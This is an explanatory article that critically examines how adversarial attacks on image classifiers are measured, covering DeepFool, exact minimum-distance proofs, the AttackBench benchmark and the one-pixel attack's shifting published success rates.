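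DeepFool overestimates the smallest perturbation, which makes networks look more robust than they are, so the fragility that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2015 is not in doubt. If DeepFool overestimated the distances for GoogLeNet by the same factor as for the undefended ImageNet network here, the smallest perturbations would be about 1/1,800 as long as the image, instead of 1/500.

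### Exact distances on small networks

The best attack in a comparison may still find a perturbation much larger than the smallest one that works. To check, researchers need a method that can prove no smaller perturbation would fool the classifier.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). Given a network, an image and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. They started from an example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and repeatedly halved the range in which the minimum distance could lie, until it was less than 0.001 wide.

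Proofs of this kind are slow. Marro and Lombardi show that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the standard units that output max(0, x). Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues therefore used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each network and norm, they ran 90 searches, covering nine wrong target labels for each of ten images. The solver finished only 38 searches in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ1 on the ordinary network, and 81 in ℓ∞ and 64 in ℓ1 on an adversarially trained version.

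In the ℓ∞ searches that finished, the Carlini–Wagner distances were on average within about 12% of the minimum on both networks. In ℓ1 on the adversarially trained network, they were within about 6%. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result, because the attack had settled on a nearby solution that no small change could improve. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a little toward the true nearest example, the attack found it, but starting from random points did not help much.

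In this small test, the attack's error was modest and similar for both networks, so it barely affected the measured benefit of the defence. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks in ℓ∞, adversarial training increased the exact average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, or 4.2 times. The attack's own average distances rose from 0.042 to 0.18, or 4.3 times.

Carlini and colleagues did not test DeepFool. Marro and Lombardi included it in a larger study, but mainly as one of a pool of seven methods. They computed the exact ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example for about 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine small networks per dataset, which took around 45,000 hours of processor-core time. The nearest example found by any of the seven methods was on average 4.1% farther away than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% farther on CIFAR-10. They write that DeepFool is not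 the strongest attack but gives adequate results in very few calls to the model.

These results suggest that a varied set of good attacks can come close to the smallest perturbation, but the networks were far from typical. The largest had about 80,000 weights, and with ordinary training the networks classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The averages also leave out 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples, for which the solver could not establish the minimum. Nobody has comparable exact distances for networks of the size used in practice.

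### AttackBench

The broadest comparison for larger networks is *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the models they test it on, and they often give different attacks different amounts of computation. AttackBench runs every attack on the same models and images with the same limit of 2,000 passes per image, where a forward pass computes the model's logits and a backward pass computes a gradient.

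AttackBench covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six software libraries and the original authors' code. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, although their breakdown by dataset adds up to 650. The CIFAR-10 part uses all 10,000 test images and five models, one of them undefended. The ImageNet part uses 5,000 images and four models, again with one undefended. AttackBench records the best adversarial example each attack found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one. It runs fixed-budget attacks repeatedly at different budgets so that they too produce a distance for each image.

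The benchmark then gives each attack an optimality score. For every image it takes the smallest distance that any attack found, and treats these distances as the results of an imaginary best attack. It draws a robustness curve for the real attack and another for the best one, up to the budget ε₀ at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image. With clean accuracy ρ, the score is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best curve)

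An attack scores 100% if it matches the best distance on every image and 0% if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀. The final score is the average over the models.

Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and the best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4, and the area under the best curve is the average distance, 2.5. An attack that doubles every distance finds 2, 4, 6 and 8. Anything beyond 4 counts as 4, so the area under its curve is 3.5. Its score is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 2.5), or 33%. If the best distances are 1, 1, 1 and 4 instead, an attack that doubles them scores 67%. The same relative error can produce very different scores, depending on how the distances are spread and how far away the hardest image lies.

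In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in the ART library, while the best attack, DDN, scored 92.9%. In ℓ∞, DeepFool scored 46.8% in Foolbox, against 97.6% for the best attack. DeepFool was among the five worst implementations in each norm. Because the score compares areas, 40.6% does not mean that DeepFool's perturbations were about two and a half times too long. The scores are also averages, and results differed widely between models.

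| CIFAR-10 model | DeepFool, ℓ2 | Best attack, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | Best attack, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2 | 98.9 | 67.0 | 99.5 |
| Trained for provable robustness | 57.6 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 97.8 |
| Adversarially trained, for unseen attacks | 27.1 | 98.0 | 27.0 | 99.0 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.9 | 95.8 | 0.9 | 95.8 |
| Adversarially trained, with extra data | 50.0 | 98.4 | 59.7 | 99.8 |

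DeepFool did far better than its average suggests on the undefended model, the kind of network Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it for. Excluding the defence that obscures gradients, its ℓ2 average would be 50.5%. That defence makes the gradient a poor guide to the boundary, and DeepFool uses the gradient to choose both the direction and the length of each step. In ℓ2, Foolbox's version still changed the label of every image, but its perturbations were so large that almost none of them counted toward the score. An attack can therefore have a 100% success rate when perturbation size is unlimited and still be almost useless for measuring robustness.

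AttackBench also tests the fast gradient sign method more fairly than the DeepFool paper did, because it searches for the best ε for each image. The method averaged 62.9% in ℓ∞, compared with DeepFool's 46.8%. DeepFool scored higher on the undefended model, with 67.0% against 56.2%, but lower on all four defended ones.

AttackBench compares attacks with each other, so even a score of 100% would not prove that an attack had found the smallest possible perturbation. Its creators also have a stake in the results. Jérôme Rony is the first author of DDN and maintains one of the best-performing libraries, and other team members developed other attacks that rank near the top. However, AttackBench scores every attack by the same rule, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who were promoting a rival attack, also found that DDN's distances were well below DeepFool's.

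### Different code for the same attack

The gap between DeepFool's scores in Foolbox and ART is modest compared with others in AttackBench. APGD, which takes repeated gradient steps and adjusts their size automatically, scored 90.9% in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 with its authors' code and about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of five random starting points instead of one, which makes the attack run out of passes before it has tried smaller budgets.

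An attack's original code does not always perform best. On ImageNet in ℓ2, APGD scored 36.2% with its original code and 95.9% in the library AdvLib. The two versions used different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, including one that could crash the TorchAttacks library's version of DeepFool while it processed a batch of images.

ART's DeepFool used all 2,000 passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and failed to produce adversarial examples for 22% of the images. Foolbox's version succeeded on all the images with 161 passes. A robustness figure obtained with DeepFool is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also names the code and its settings.

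### Training and measuring with the same attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to make networks more robust. They trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on images that DeepFool had altered. The robustness measure ρ_adv rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for Network in Network, one of the two CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy on unaltered images also improved slightly. For example, LeNet's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.6% to 20.0%.

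Training on images altered by the fast gradient sign method instead raised LeNet's error to 28.6%, and in some cases it reduced the measured robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were so large that some altered digits really did look like other digits. To test this, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before training on them. The resulting networks were less robust, which supports their explanation.

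However, DeepFool was used both to create the training images and to measure the gain. The nearest boundary may have moved further away, or the network may have changed so that DeepFool takes a worse route to it. Either would increase ρ_adv. The second possibility is serious because DeepFool's error varies so much between networks. If its distances went from twice the true minimum to three times, measured robustness would rise by 50% even if the true minimum had not changed.

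The DeepFool paper reports an experiment in which Network in Network was trained on images from the fast gradient sign method, and its robustness was then measured with both attacks. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. The paper concludes that accurate measurement is crucial, but it does not use a different attack to check the gains it reports for DeepFool.

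Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did make such a check for SuperDeepFool. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on its perturbations and used five attacks to compare it with an existing network trained on DDN's. Measured with SuperDeepFool, the new network's average distance was 31% greater (1.06 against 0.81). Measured with the other four attacks, it was 1% to 39% greater. SuperDeepFool also found the shortest average perturbation on the network trained to resist it, so the network had not just become resistant to that one attack. The DeepFool paper offers no such evidence. Its gains may well be real, particularly on small networks like LeNet, where DeepFool's directions are fairly accurate, but their reported sizes of 50% and 40% are unconfirmed.

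### DeepFool as a first estimate

DeepFool's great advantage is that it needs little computation. On AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 model, the original code scored 67.2% with about 28 passes per image, while DDN scored 98.0% using all 2,000 allowed. FAB and SuperDeepFool build on DeepFool's linear step.

Other attacks come closer to the smallest perturbation with a similar amount of computation. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool needed 25 gradients compared with DeepFool's 14, and its median perturbation was about a third as large. The Trust Region attack, from 2018, limits each step to a region where the linear approximation should hold. It scored 87.6% in ℓ2 on AttackBench's undefended model, using 81 passes. Scionis and colleagues included DDN but not DeepFool in the pool of attacks they assembled in 2026 to estimate minimum distances.

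A rough estimate is enough when a model is clearly weak. Tests of defences on CIFAR-10 commonly use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. DeepFool's median distance on the undefended network is 0.26, so at least half the images can be misclassified within that budget. But on the robust MNIST network, DeepFool's median of 5.31 would suggest that most images can't be misclassified within a budget of 2, while SuperDeepFool's median of 1.37 shows that at least half of them can.

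## How does the one-pixel attack work, and what do its success rates count?

DeepFool and its successors change many pixels slightly, and they need the model's gradients to do so. The one-pixel attack changes one pixel to any colour and uses only the model's output probabilities. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reported that this changed the label of roughly 70% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. They revised the paper several times up to October 2019, the year a journal published it. The final version gives success rates of 23% to 35% on the standard CIFAR-10 test images.

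### Searching without gradients

The attack tries to raise the probability of a chosen wrong label. If fₜ(x) is the probability that the model gives to label t for the image x, the attacker wants to

maximise fₜ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ 1

where the ℓ0 norm counts pixels. The constraint limits how many pixels change, but not by how much.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues search among them with differential evolution, a general optimisation method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and creates new ones using the differences between them. Each candidate consists of five numbers (x, y, R, G, B), which give the pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The attack on one image with one target label goes as follows.

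1. Create 400 random candidates. Every position is equally likely, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.
2. Apply each candidate to a separate copy of the image, and record the probability that the model gives to the target label.
3. For each of the 400 places in the population, pick three different candidates a, b and c at random and breed a child, a + 0.5 × (b − c).
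4. Test the child on the image. If it gives the target label a higher probability than the candidate that already holds that place, it takes the place.
5. Repeat the breeding and testing for up to 100 generations, or until the target label's probability exceeds 90%.

Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b is (14, 6, 120, 60, 30) and c is (8, 10, 100, 20, 70). The difference b − c is (6, −4, 20, 40, −40), and half of it is (3, −2, 10, 20, −20). Adding this to a gives the child (13, 10, 210, 60, 70), a slightly different shade of red three pixels horizontally and two vertically from a. The attack then compares the child with an existing candidate. If the target label's probability is 0.12 with that candidate and 0.31 with the child, the child replaces the candidate. If the probability with the child is 0.08, the attack discards the child.

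The differences between candidates set the size of the steps. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so children land far from candidate a. As the better candidates gather around a few positions and colours, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Each child can replace only one candidate, so a single good candidate does not immediately displace the rest, and the population can keep exploring several parts of the image.

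The version that Su and colleagues posted in November 2017 almost certainly misprints the formula, with a plus sign between b and c where the standard method has a minus sign. The final version has the minus sign. With a plus sign, the child in the example would be (21, 20, 310, 80, 140), whose red value is above the maximum of 255, and a typical child in the first generation would have coordinates of about 33 on an image 32 pixels wide.

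Anyone who programs the attack from this description has to decide how to handle invalid values. Nearly a third of the initial colour values fall below 0 or above 255. If the program moves them to the nearest valid value, about two-thirds of the initial candidates will have at least one colour value at 0 or 255. Halving a difference can also produce a fractional position, which the program has to round.

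A full run tests about 40,000 altered images, or one in every 430,000 possible one-pixel changes. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of images for which some one-pixel change would work.

### How large is a one-pixel change?

A one-pixel change is the smallest possible in ℓ0, but not small in other norms. On CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues found that successful attacks changed each of the pixel's three colour values by 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on average, depending on the network. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the average ℓ2 length was therefore at least 0.84 on the network with the smallest changes. This exceeds the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and is more than three times DeepFool's median distance of 0.26 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

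The success of the one-pixel attack shows that networks also fail under a very different kind of change from those DeepFool had found, not that they fail under smaller ones. Su and colleagues describe other attacks as searching a sphere around the image and their own as searching thin slices through it. For colour images, each slice is a cube whose three dimensions are the red, green and blue values of one pixel, with one cube for each of the image's 1,024 pixels.

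Changing only one pixel also severely limits the attacker if a network responds to its inputs roughly as a linear classifier does. In the earlier linear example, tiny changes to every value of a CIFAR-10 image shifted the score by 3.07. Changing the three color values of one pixel by 0.5 each would shift it by only 0.15. To succeed, the attack needs a pixel to which the network is unusually sensitive, or an image close to a boundary between classes. Its success rate should therefore depend heavily on how confident the network is about the test images.

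### Two sets of CIFAR-10 results

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), with a clean accuracy of 85.6%; VGG16, with 83.3%; and Network in Network, with 87.2%. The Network in Network architecture also appears in the DeepFool paper.

The main experiment used 500 random images for each network from the test set of a CIFAR-10 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Each image underwent nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong label. The targeted success rate is the share of all attacks that produced the intended label. The untargeted success rate is the share of images for which at least one of the nine attacks succeeded. If two of the nine attacks on an image succeed, the image counts as two successes out of nine in the targeted rate and as one success in the untargeted rate.

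The researchers later repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using 300 images for the targeted attacks. They also took another sample of 500 images and ran one direct untargeted attack on each image instead of nine targeted ones.

| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Kaggle images, any of nine targets | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
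| Original test set, targeted | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |
| Original test set, any of nine targets | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
| Original test set, direct untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

On the original test set, the two ways of measuring untargeted success agree to within about three percentage points, a gap no larger than expected from samples of 300 and 500 images. The gap between the two sets of images is much larger. When success on any of nine targets is counted for both sets, the rate on the original test set is lower by 46 points for AllConv, 40 for Network in Network and 33 for VGG16.

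The networks' ranking also changes between the two image sets. VGG16 had the lowest targeted success rate of the three on Kaggle's images, which would make it the most robust, but the highest on the original test set.

The targeted rates are averages over pairs of classes that vary widely in difficulty. The attack could often turn a cat into a dog but hardly ever into a car. On the original images, it often turned ships into aeroplanes, but the reverse was much rarer. Su and colleagues report that it could turn one photograph of a dog into any of the nine other classes by changing one pixel, with nearly 100% confidence each time.

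### Why the success rates fell

The images themselves are one likely reason. Kaggle's test set contains 300,000 images, but only 10,000 count toward a contestant's score. The other 290,000 are there to make it hard to cheat by labelling the images by hand, according to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. A random sample of 500 would contain about 17 of the images that count. Su and colleagues found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred images in the set, and some with a few random bad pixels. They regard these images as a realistic test because images in practical use may contain unknown noise. They suggest that the attack is harder on the original test set because the networks classify those cleaner images more accurately and with more confidence.

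Su and colleagues also counted different images in the two experiments. On the original test set, they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. On the Kaggle test set, they attacked all the images and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. An image that the network had already mislabelled therefore counted as a success only if the attack changed the label. An attack that corrected a mistake, such as by changing the label of a cat from "dog" to "cat", would also count as a success.

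Misclassified images probably lie close to a boundary, so including them should raise the success rate, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suppose AllConv mislabelled 14.4% of Kaggle's images, in line with its reported accuracy, and the attack changed the label of every one. The attack's success rate on the remaining images would still be 63%, compared with 68.71% overall. For misclassified images to explain the whole drop, AllConv would have to mislabel about 60% of Kaggle's images, Network in Network 58% and VGG16 48%. The networks may well do worse on blurred and clipped images, but error rates that high seem unlikely.

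Su and colleagues also removed a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from AllConv, then retrained these two networks and VGG16 to about the same accuracy as before. They report no structural change to VGG16, but its untargeted success rate still fell by half, so the structural changes can't be the only cause of the drop. Retraining could also have contributed, because two training runs of the same architecture can produce networks that differ in robustness.

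Finally, the stopping rule changed. Targeted runs on Kaggle's images continued until the target label's probability exceeded 90%, but those on the original test set stopped as soon as the target label overtook the original one. Suppose a run aiming for "deer" reaches probabilities of 0.30 for the original label "cat", 0.34 for "deer" and 0.36 for "dog". The run stops, but the attack has failed because the image is now labelled "dog". A few more generations might have brought "deer" to the top, so the new rule may have lowered the targeted rates, which fell more steeply than the untargeted ones. It can't explain the fall in untargeted success, because the original label is no longer first when the run stops.

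All these changes happened together, so the published results don't show how much each contributed. Isolating the effect of the images would require attacking the same trained networks on both test sets, with the same stopping rule, and counting only correctly classified images.

### Confidence depends on when the search stops

Attack papers often report how confident the network was in its wrong answers, since a confident mistake seems more alarming than a narrow one. The 2017 version of the one-pixel paper reported an average confidence of 97.47% over the three networks, and the final version reports 74.03% for the Kaggle images. On the original test set, average confidence for the direct untargeted attack ranged from 54% to 60%.

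The stopping rule explains part of this pattern. In 2017 Su and colleagues ran each attack until the target label's probability exceeded 99%, for up to 75 generations. The later rule for Kaggle's images stopped the attack at 90%, and the rule for the original test set stopped it when the target label overtook the original label. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes will usually end with a confidence not far above one half, even if more searching would have raised it.

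However, the change from 99% to 90% doesn't fully explain the fall from 97.47% to 74.03%. A run that reaches 99% passes 90% on the way, so almost all the successful runs of 2017 would also have reached 90%. If nothing else had changed, the average would have stayed above about 86% on every network. The final version's averages are 79%, 75% and 68%, so the networks, the images or some other part of the procedure must have changed too.

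### How much does evolution help?

Su and colleagues tested whether differential evolution was worth using by comparing it with a random search on Kaggle's images. The random search repeatedly gives a random pixel a random colour, and succeeds if any change alters the label.

| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

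Evolution did better than random search on every network, and on VGG16 it succeeded four times as often. But the paper is inconsistent about how many changes the random search tried. It first describes 100 per image, then states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. A population of 400 and a limit of 100 generations would give only 40,000, though counting both 400 parents and 400 children in each generation would give 80,000.

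The two accounts imply very different levels of vulnerability in the networks. If 100 random changes have an even chance of fooling a network on some image, about one in 145 of all possible one-pixel changes to that image must work. If an even chance takes 80,000 random changes, only about one in 115,000 works. Su and colleagues conclude from the random search's success that vulnerable pixels are quite common in AllConv and Network in Network. That conclusion is well founded if the search made 100 tries, but much weaker if it made 80,000.

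The comparison between the two methods also depends on how many tries random search had. If it had only 100, it achieved 72% of evolution's success rate on AllConv with a tiny fraction of the evaluations, and a longer search might have closed the gap. If it had 80,000, it had about twice as many as a single evolutionary run and still did worse, which would be good evidence for evolution. Even then, the budgets would not be equal, because evolution's untargeted rate combines nine runs per image, with up to 360,000 evaluations in all.

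Most successful runs needed far fewer evaluations than the maximum. The average was 12,400 for Network in Network, 16,000 for AllConv and 20,000 for VGG16, or 31, 40 and 50 generations. In some of the successful runs that Su and colleagues plotted, the probability of the original label fell smoothly, while in others it dropped abruptly between generations.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early deep network with a clean accuracy of 57.3%. They resized each photograph to 227 × 227 pixels and changed one of its 51,529 pixels. These images have about 50 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, but the search used the same limits of 400 candidates and 100 generations.

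The attack was untargeted, meaning that it lowered the probability of the true label rather than raising the probability of a chosen one. It stopped when the true label's probability fell below 5%, and it succeeded if some other label then had the highest probability. The success rate was 16.04%, with an average confidence of 22.91%.

This result comes from only 105 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 24%. The interval accounts only for chance in picking the images. It doesn't account for working pixels that the limited search may have missed, or for the effect of pre-processing. Su and colleagues warn that cropping the photographs instead of resizing them could change both AlexNet's accuracy and the attack's success rate.

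A 2018 revision reported a success rate of 41.2% for the same network, 2.6 times the final figure, with an average confidence of 5.5%. The same team used the same method in both experiments, but the earlier one used 600 images from ImageNet's validation set, while the final one used images from its test set. The confidence interval for the earlier success rate runs from about 37% to 45%, well above the final figure, so chance in picking the images is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

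The final success rate can't include every image that AlexNet already got wrong. At 57.3% accuracy, AlexNet would mislabel about 45 of 105 images, but the attack succeeded on about 17.

The figures do not support Su and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the low confidence, that the attack makes AlexNet's output nearly uniform over the 1,000 classes. A uniform distribution would give each class a probability of 0.1%. When the winning label has 22.91%, the other 999 average about 0.08% each, roughly 300 times less. The confidence is low because the attack only lowers the probability of the true label, without favouring any single alternative.

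### Success rates that do not match whole numbers of images

A success rate measured on 500 images must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, because each image adds that much. All the untargeted results for the original test set match whole numbers of images. The direct attack's rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% are 113, 176 and 157 images out of 500, and the rates for success on any of nine targets correspond to 68, 96 and 91 out of 300. The targeted rates also match whole numbers, with 92, 129 and 152 successes in 2,700 attempts.

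The success rates for Kaggle's images don't correspond to whole numbers of images. Out of 500 images, 68.71% would be 343.55, 71.66% would be 358.3 and 63.53% would be 317.65. On ImageNet, 16.04% of 105 images would be 16.84, but 17 successes out of 106 would give a rate that rounds to 16.04%. The 2018 rate for ImageNet doesn't correspond to a whole number of its 600 images either.

The results could still be correct despite this arithmetic, because the samples may have differed slightly from the stated sizes, for example if some runs failed to finish. But readers can't work out how many images the attack fooled in the experiments behind the best-known figures, although they can for the original test set.

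### Where the quoted figures come from

Some surveys still report that the one-pixel attack fools networks on 70.97% of images with 97.47% confidence. Both numbers are averages over the three CIFAR-10 networks and come from the abstract of the November 2017 version of the paper. Su and colleagues replaced both in later versions.

| Version | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 | Average | Average confidence | AlexNet on ImageNet |
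|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 73.80% | 73.04% | 66.08% | 70.97% | 97.47% | – |
| 2018 revision | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | 68.36% | 73.22% | 41.2% |
| Final, Kaggle images | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% | 67.97% | 74.03% | 16.04% |
| Final, original test set | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% | 29.73% | 56.74% | – |

The averages in the last row are not in the paper, but are calculated from its results for the direct untargeted attack in the same way as the averages above them. The success rate of 29.73% is less than half the figure quoted in surveys.

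Readers of the early versions also had no reason to suspect that the images were unusual. The 2017 version describes them as random images from the CIFAR-10 test set. The 2018 revision refers simply to CIFAR-10, but its rates for AllConv and VGG16 are identical to those the final version reports for Kaggle's images, so both sets of rates presumably come from the same experiment.

The final version discloses the difference, but its abstract still gives 67.97% first and mentions the original test set without giving a number. Some of its text also seems to date from before the new experiment. One table compares the attack with the fast gradient sign method, which changes all 1,024 pixels and succeeds on more than 90% of the images. According to the caption, one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images". That was a fair description in 2017, when the table gave rates of 73.04% and 66.08%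 for the one-pixel attack, but the rates in the final table are 35.20% and 31.40%.

### From success rate to robust accuracy

The results on the original test set count only images that the network first classified correctly, so they can be converted into robust accuracy. AllConv classified about 85.6% of images correctly, and the direct attack changed the label of 22.60% of the correctly classified images it was tried on, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 66% against a one-pixel change. The same calculation gives about 57% for both Network in Network and VGG16. These estimates assume that the retrained networks kept their earlier accuracies, and Su and colleagues say they approximately did.

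These percentages are upper bounds, and the results for larger numbers of pixels show signs of an incomplete search. On Kaggle's images, the attack succeeded 86.53% of the time when it could change three pixels and 86.34% when it could change five. Every three-pixel change is also allowed in the five-pixel attack, so a perfect search on the same network and images could never do worse with five. According to the paper's text, both experiments used AllConv. If so, the search missed some five-pixel changes that would have worked. But the caption of the results table lists Network in Network for the five-pixel experiment, and if the caption is right, the two rates are not comparable. In the 2017 version, Su and colleagues ran all three experiments on AllConv, and the rate rose from 73.8% with one pixel to 82.0% with three and 87.3% with five.

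A researcher who runs the attack from a software library may be using a much weaker search than the paper's. By default, Torchattacks uses a population of 10 candidates and runs for 10 steps, while the paper uses 400 candidates and up to 100 generations. That is about 100 evaluations instead of up to 40,000, and no more than the smaller of the two budgets given for the random search. This leaves the search little opportunity to improve on its random starting points. A low success rate with these defaults is therefore weak evidence that the model can withstand a change to one pixel.

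## What do later searches over one or a few pixels find?

The original one-pixel search tested only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to each image. To find out how many vulnerable images it missed, researchers have tried every possible change on MNIST and searched more cleverly on CIFAR-10.

### Every one-pixel change on MNIST

A grey-scale MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are only about 200,000 ways to set one pixel. In *AESOP*, Nam and Kil (2023) tried all of them on each of the 10,000 test images, for three convolutional networks. This took 15 to 18 seconds per image.

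| Network | Clean accuracy | Images whose label one pixel can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional layers | 99.78% | 2.16% |
| Five convolutional layers | 99.73% | 1.02% |
| Four convolutional layers | 99.67% | 0.96% |

An exhaustive search tries every one-pixel change, so a failed attack here proves that no one-pixel adversarial example exists. The only uncertainty is in the count, because Nam and Kil looked for any change of label, even on images that the network already got wrong. The first network mislabelled 22 images, and one pixel could change the label of 216. Its robust accuracy is therefore between 97.62% and 97.84%, depending on how many of the 22 are among the 216.

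Vulnerable pixels tended to cluster, and only about 5% had no vulnerable neighbour in the same row or column. At 95% of the vulnerable pixels, at least ten consecutive brightness values changed the label. Nam and Kil could therefore test every tenth value, ignore the two outermost rings of pixels, and still find 214 of the first network's 216 vulnerable images in a tenth of the time.

They did not run differential evolution on the same networks, so their results don't show how many images it would have missed. Repeating the full search on colour images is impractical because, at the same speed, testing all 17 billion one-pixel changes to a single CIFAR-10 image would take about 18 days.

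### Solving for the pixel value

In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared differential evolution with concolic testing, a software-testing method that combines concrete and symbolic execution. A program runs the network on a real image but treats one input value as an unknown, v. Whenever the calculation compares two numbers, the program records the condition on v that decided the outcome. A constraint solver then looks for a value of v that would reverse one of these comparisons, and the program runs the network again with that value.

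In the paper's toy example, v starts at 2, and one of the network's comparisons, 12 > 6v + 6, is false because 6v + 6 is 18. The solver returns v = −3, which makes the comparison true and changes the toy network's label from 9 to 8. A real network makes far too many comparisons to reverse them all, so Hong and colleagues start with those involving the neurons that most influence the prediction. They count a success only if the altered image changes the original model's label.

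Each method had 900 seconds per image on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. The five models were three very small transformers and two convolutional networks.

| Model | Parameters | Differential evolution | Concolic testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 0.40 million | 4 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Transformer, two layers | 0.40 million | 8 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 0.11 million | 9 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
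| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 21 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 33 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| All five | | 75 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

Concolic testing succeeded in 236 cases where differential evolution failed, and the reverse happened in 11. Differential evolution therefore missed most of the vulnerable images in this experiment. Its success rate levelled off before the 900 seconds ran out. Hong and colleagues attribute this to a stalled search or an exhausted query budget, not to the robustness of the remaining images. They also included images that the models already misclassified, so these rates can't be compared directly with those of Su and colleagues on the original test set.

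The size of the gap needs checking, because the concolic search appears to change one colour value at a position chosen in advance, while its rival can change all three values of any pixel. On the two-layer transformer, random values at the chosen position succeeded in 1% to 5% of tests. If each test used one random value, the values that work cover perhaps 2% to 9% of the range on the images where the solver succeeded. Without a solver, a program could try all 256 brightness levels at that position in 256 runs of the model per image, or at all 3,072 positions in about 790,000 runs, four times as many as on MNIST. Trying every position would show how many saved images these models can be made to mislabel by changing one colour value.

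### Why one pixel can be enough

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input. With 3 × 3 patches, one changed pixel affects nine outputs of the first layer, up to 25 of the second and up to 49 of the third. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) traced this spread with what they call propagation maps. They ran a network on the original and altered images and subtracted one set of layer outputs from the other. At each position in a layer, the map shows the largest difference across the layer's filters.

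In one successful attack on a ResNet, the change started as a spot and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map. But the changes in some failed attacks spread just as far. One of these attacks reduced the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, and another only from 100% to 99%. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks looked much alike, although the successful changes were closer to the centre of the image. Propagation therefore explains how one pixel can influence the whole output, but not why the label changes. Whether the label changes presumably also depends on whether the pixel change favours a particular rival class and how close the image was to the decision boundary.

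Vargas and Su also tested whether the pixel's exact position matters. They ran the original attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting only successes on images the network had classified correctly. For each success, they applied the same change to a random neighbour of the attacked pixel, and then to a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 59% | 33% |
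| Same change works on a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change works on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The change is thus seven to ten times as likely to work on a neighbouring pixel as on a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image that parts of the network respond to, rather than in single pixels. This fits the groups of vulnerable pixels on MNIST. But position still matters a good deal, since the change fails on about two-thirds of neighbours.

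### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. In a patch that size, a changed pixel shares its vector with 255 others, which might dilute its effect. But attention can pass information from one patch to all the others in a single layer.

Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found no study among its 32 that tested whether cutting images into patches protects a model. The review searched for the phrases "one-pixel attack" and "single-pixel attack", so it could have missed relevant work that uses another name.

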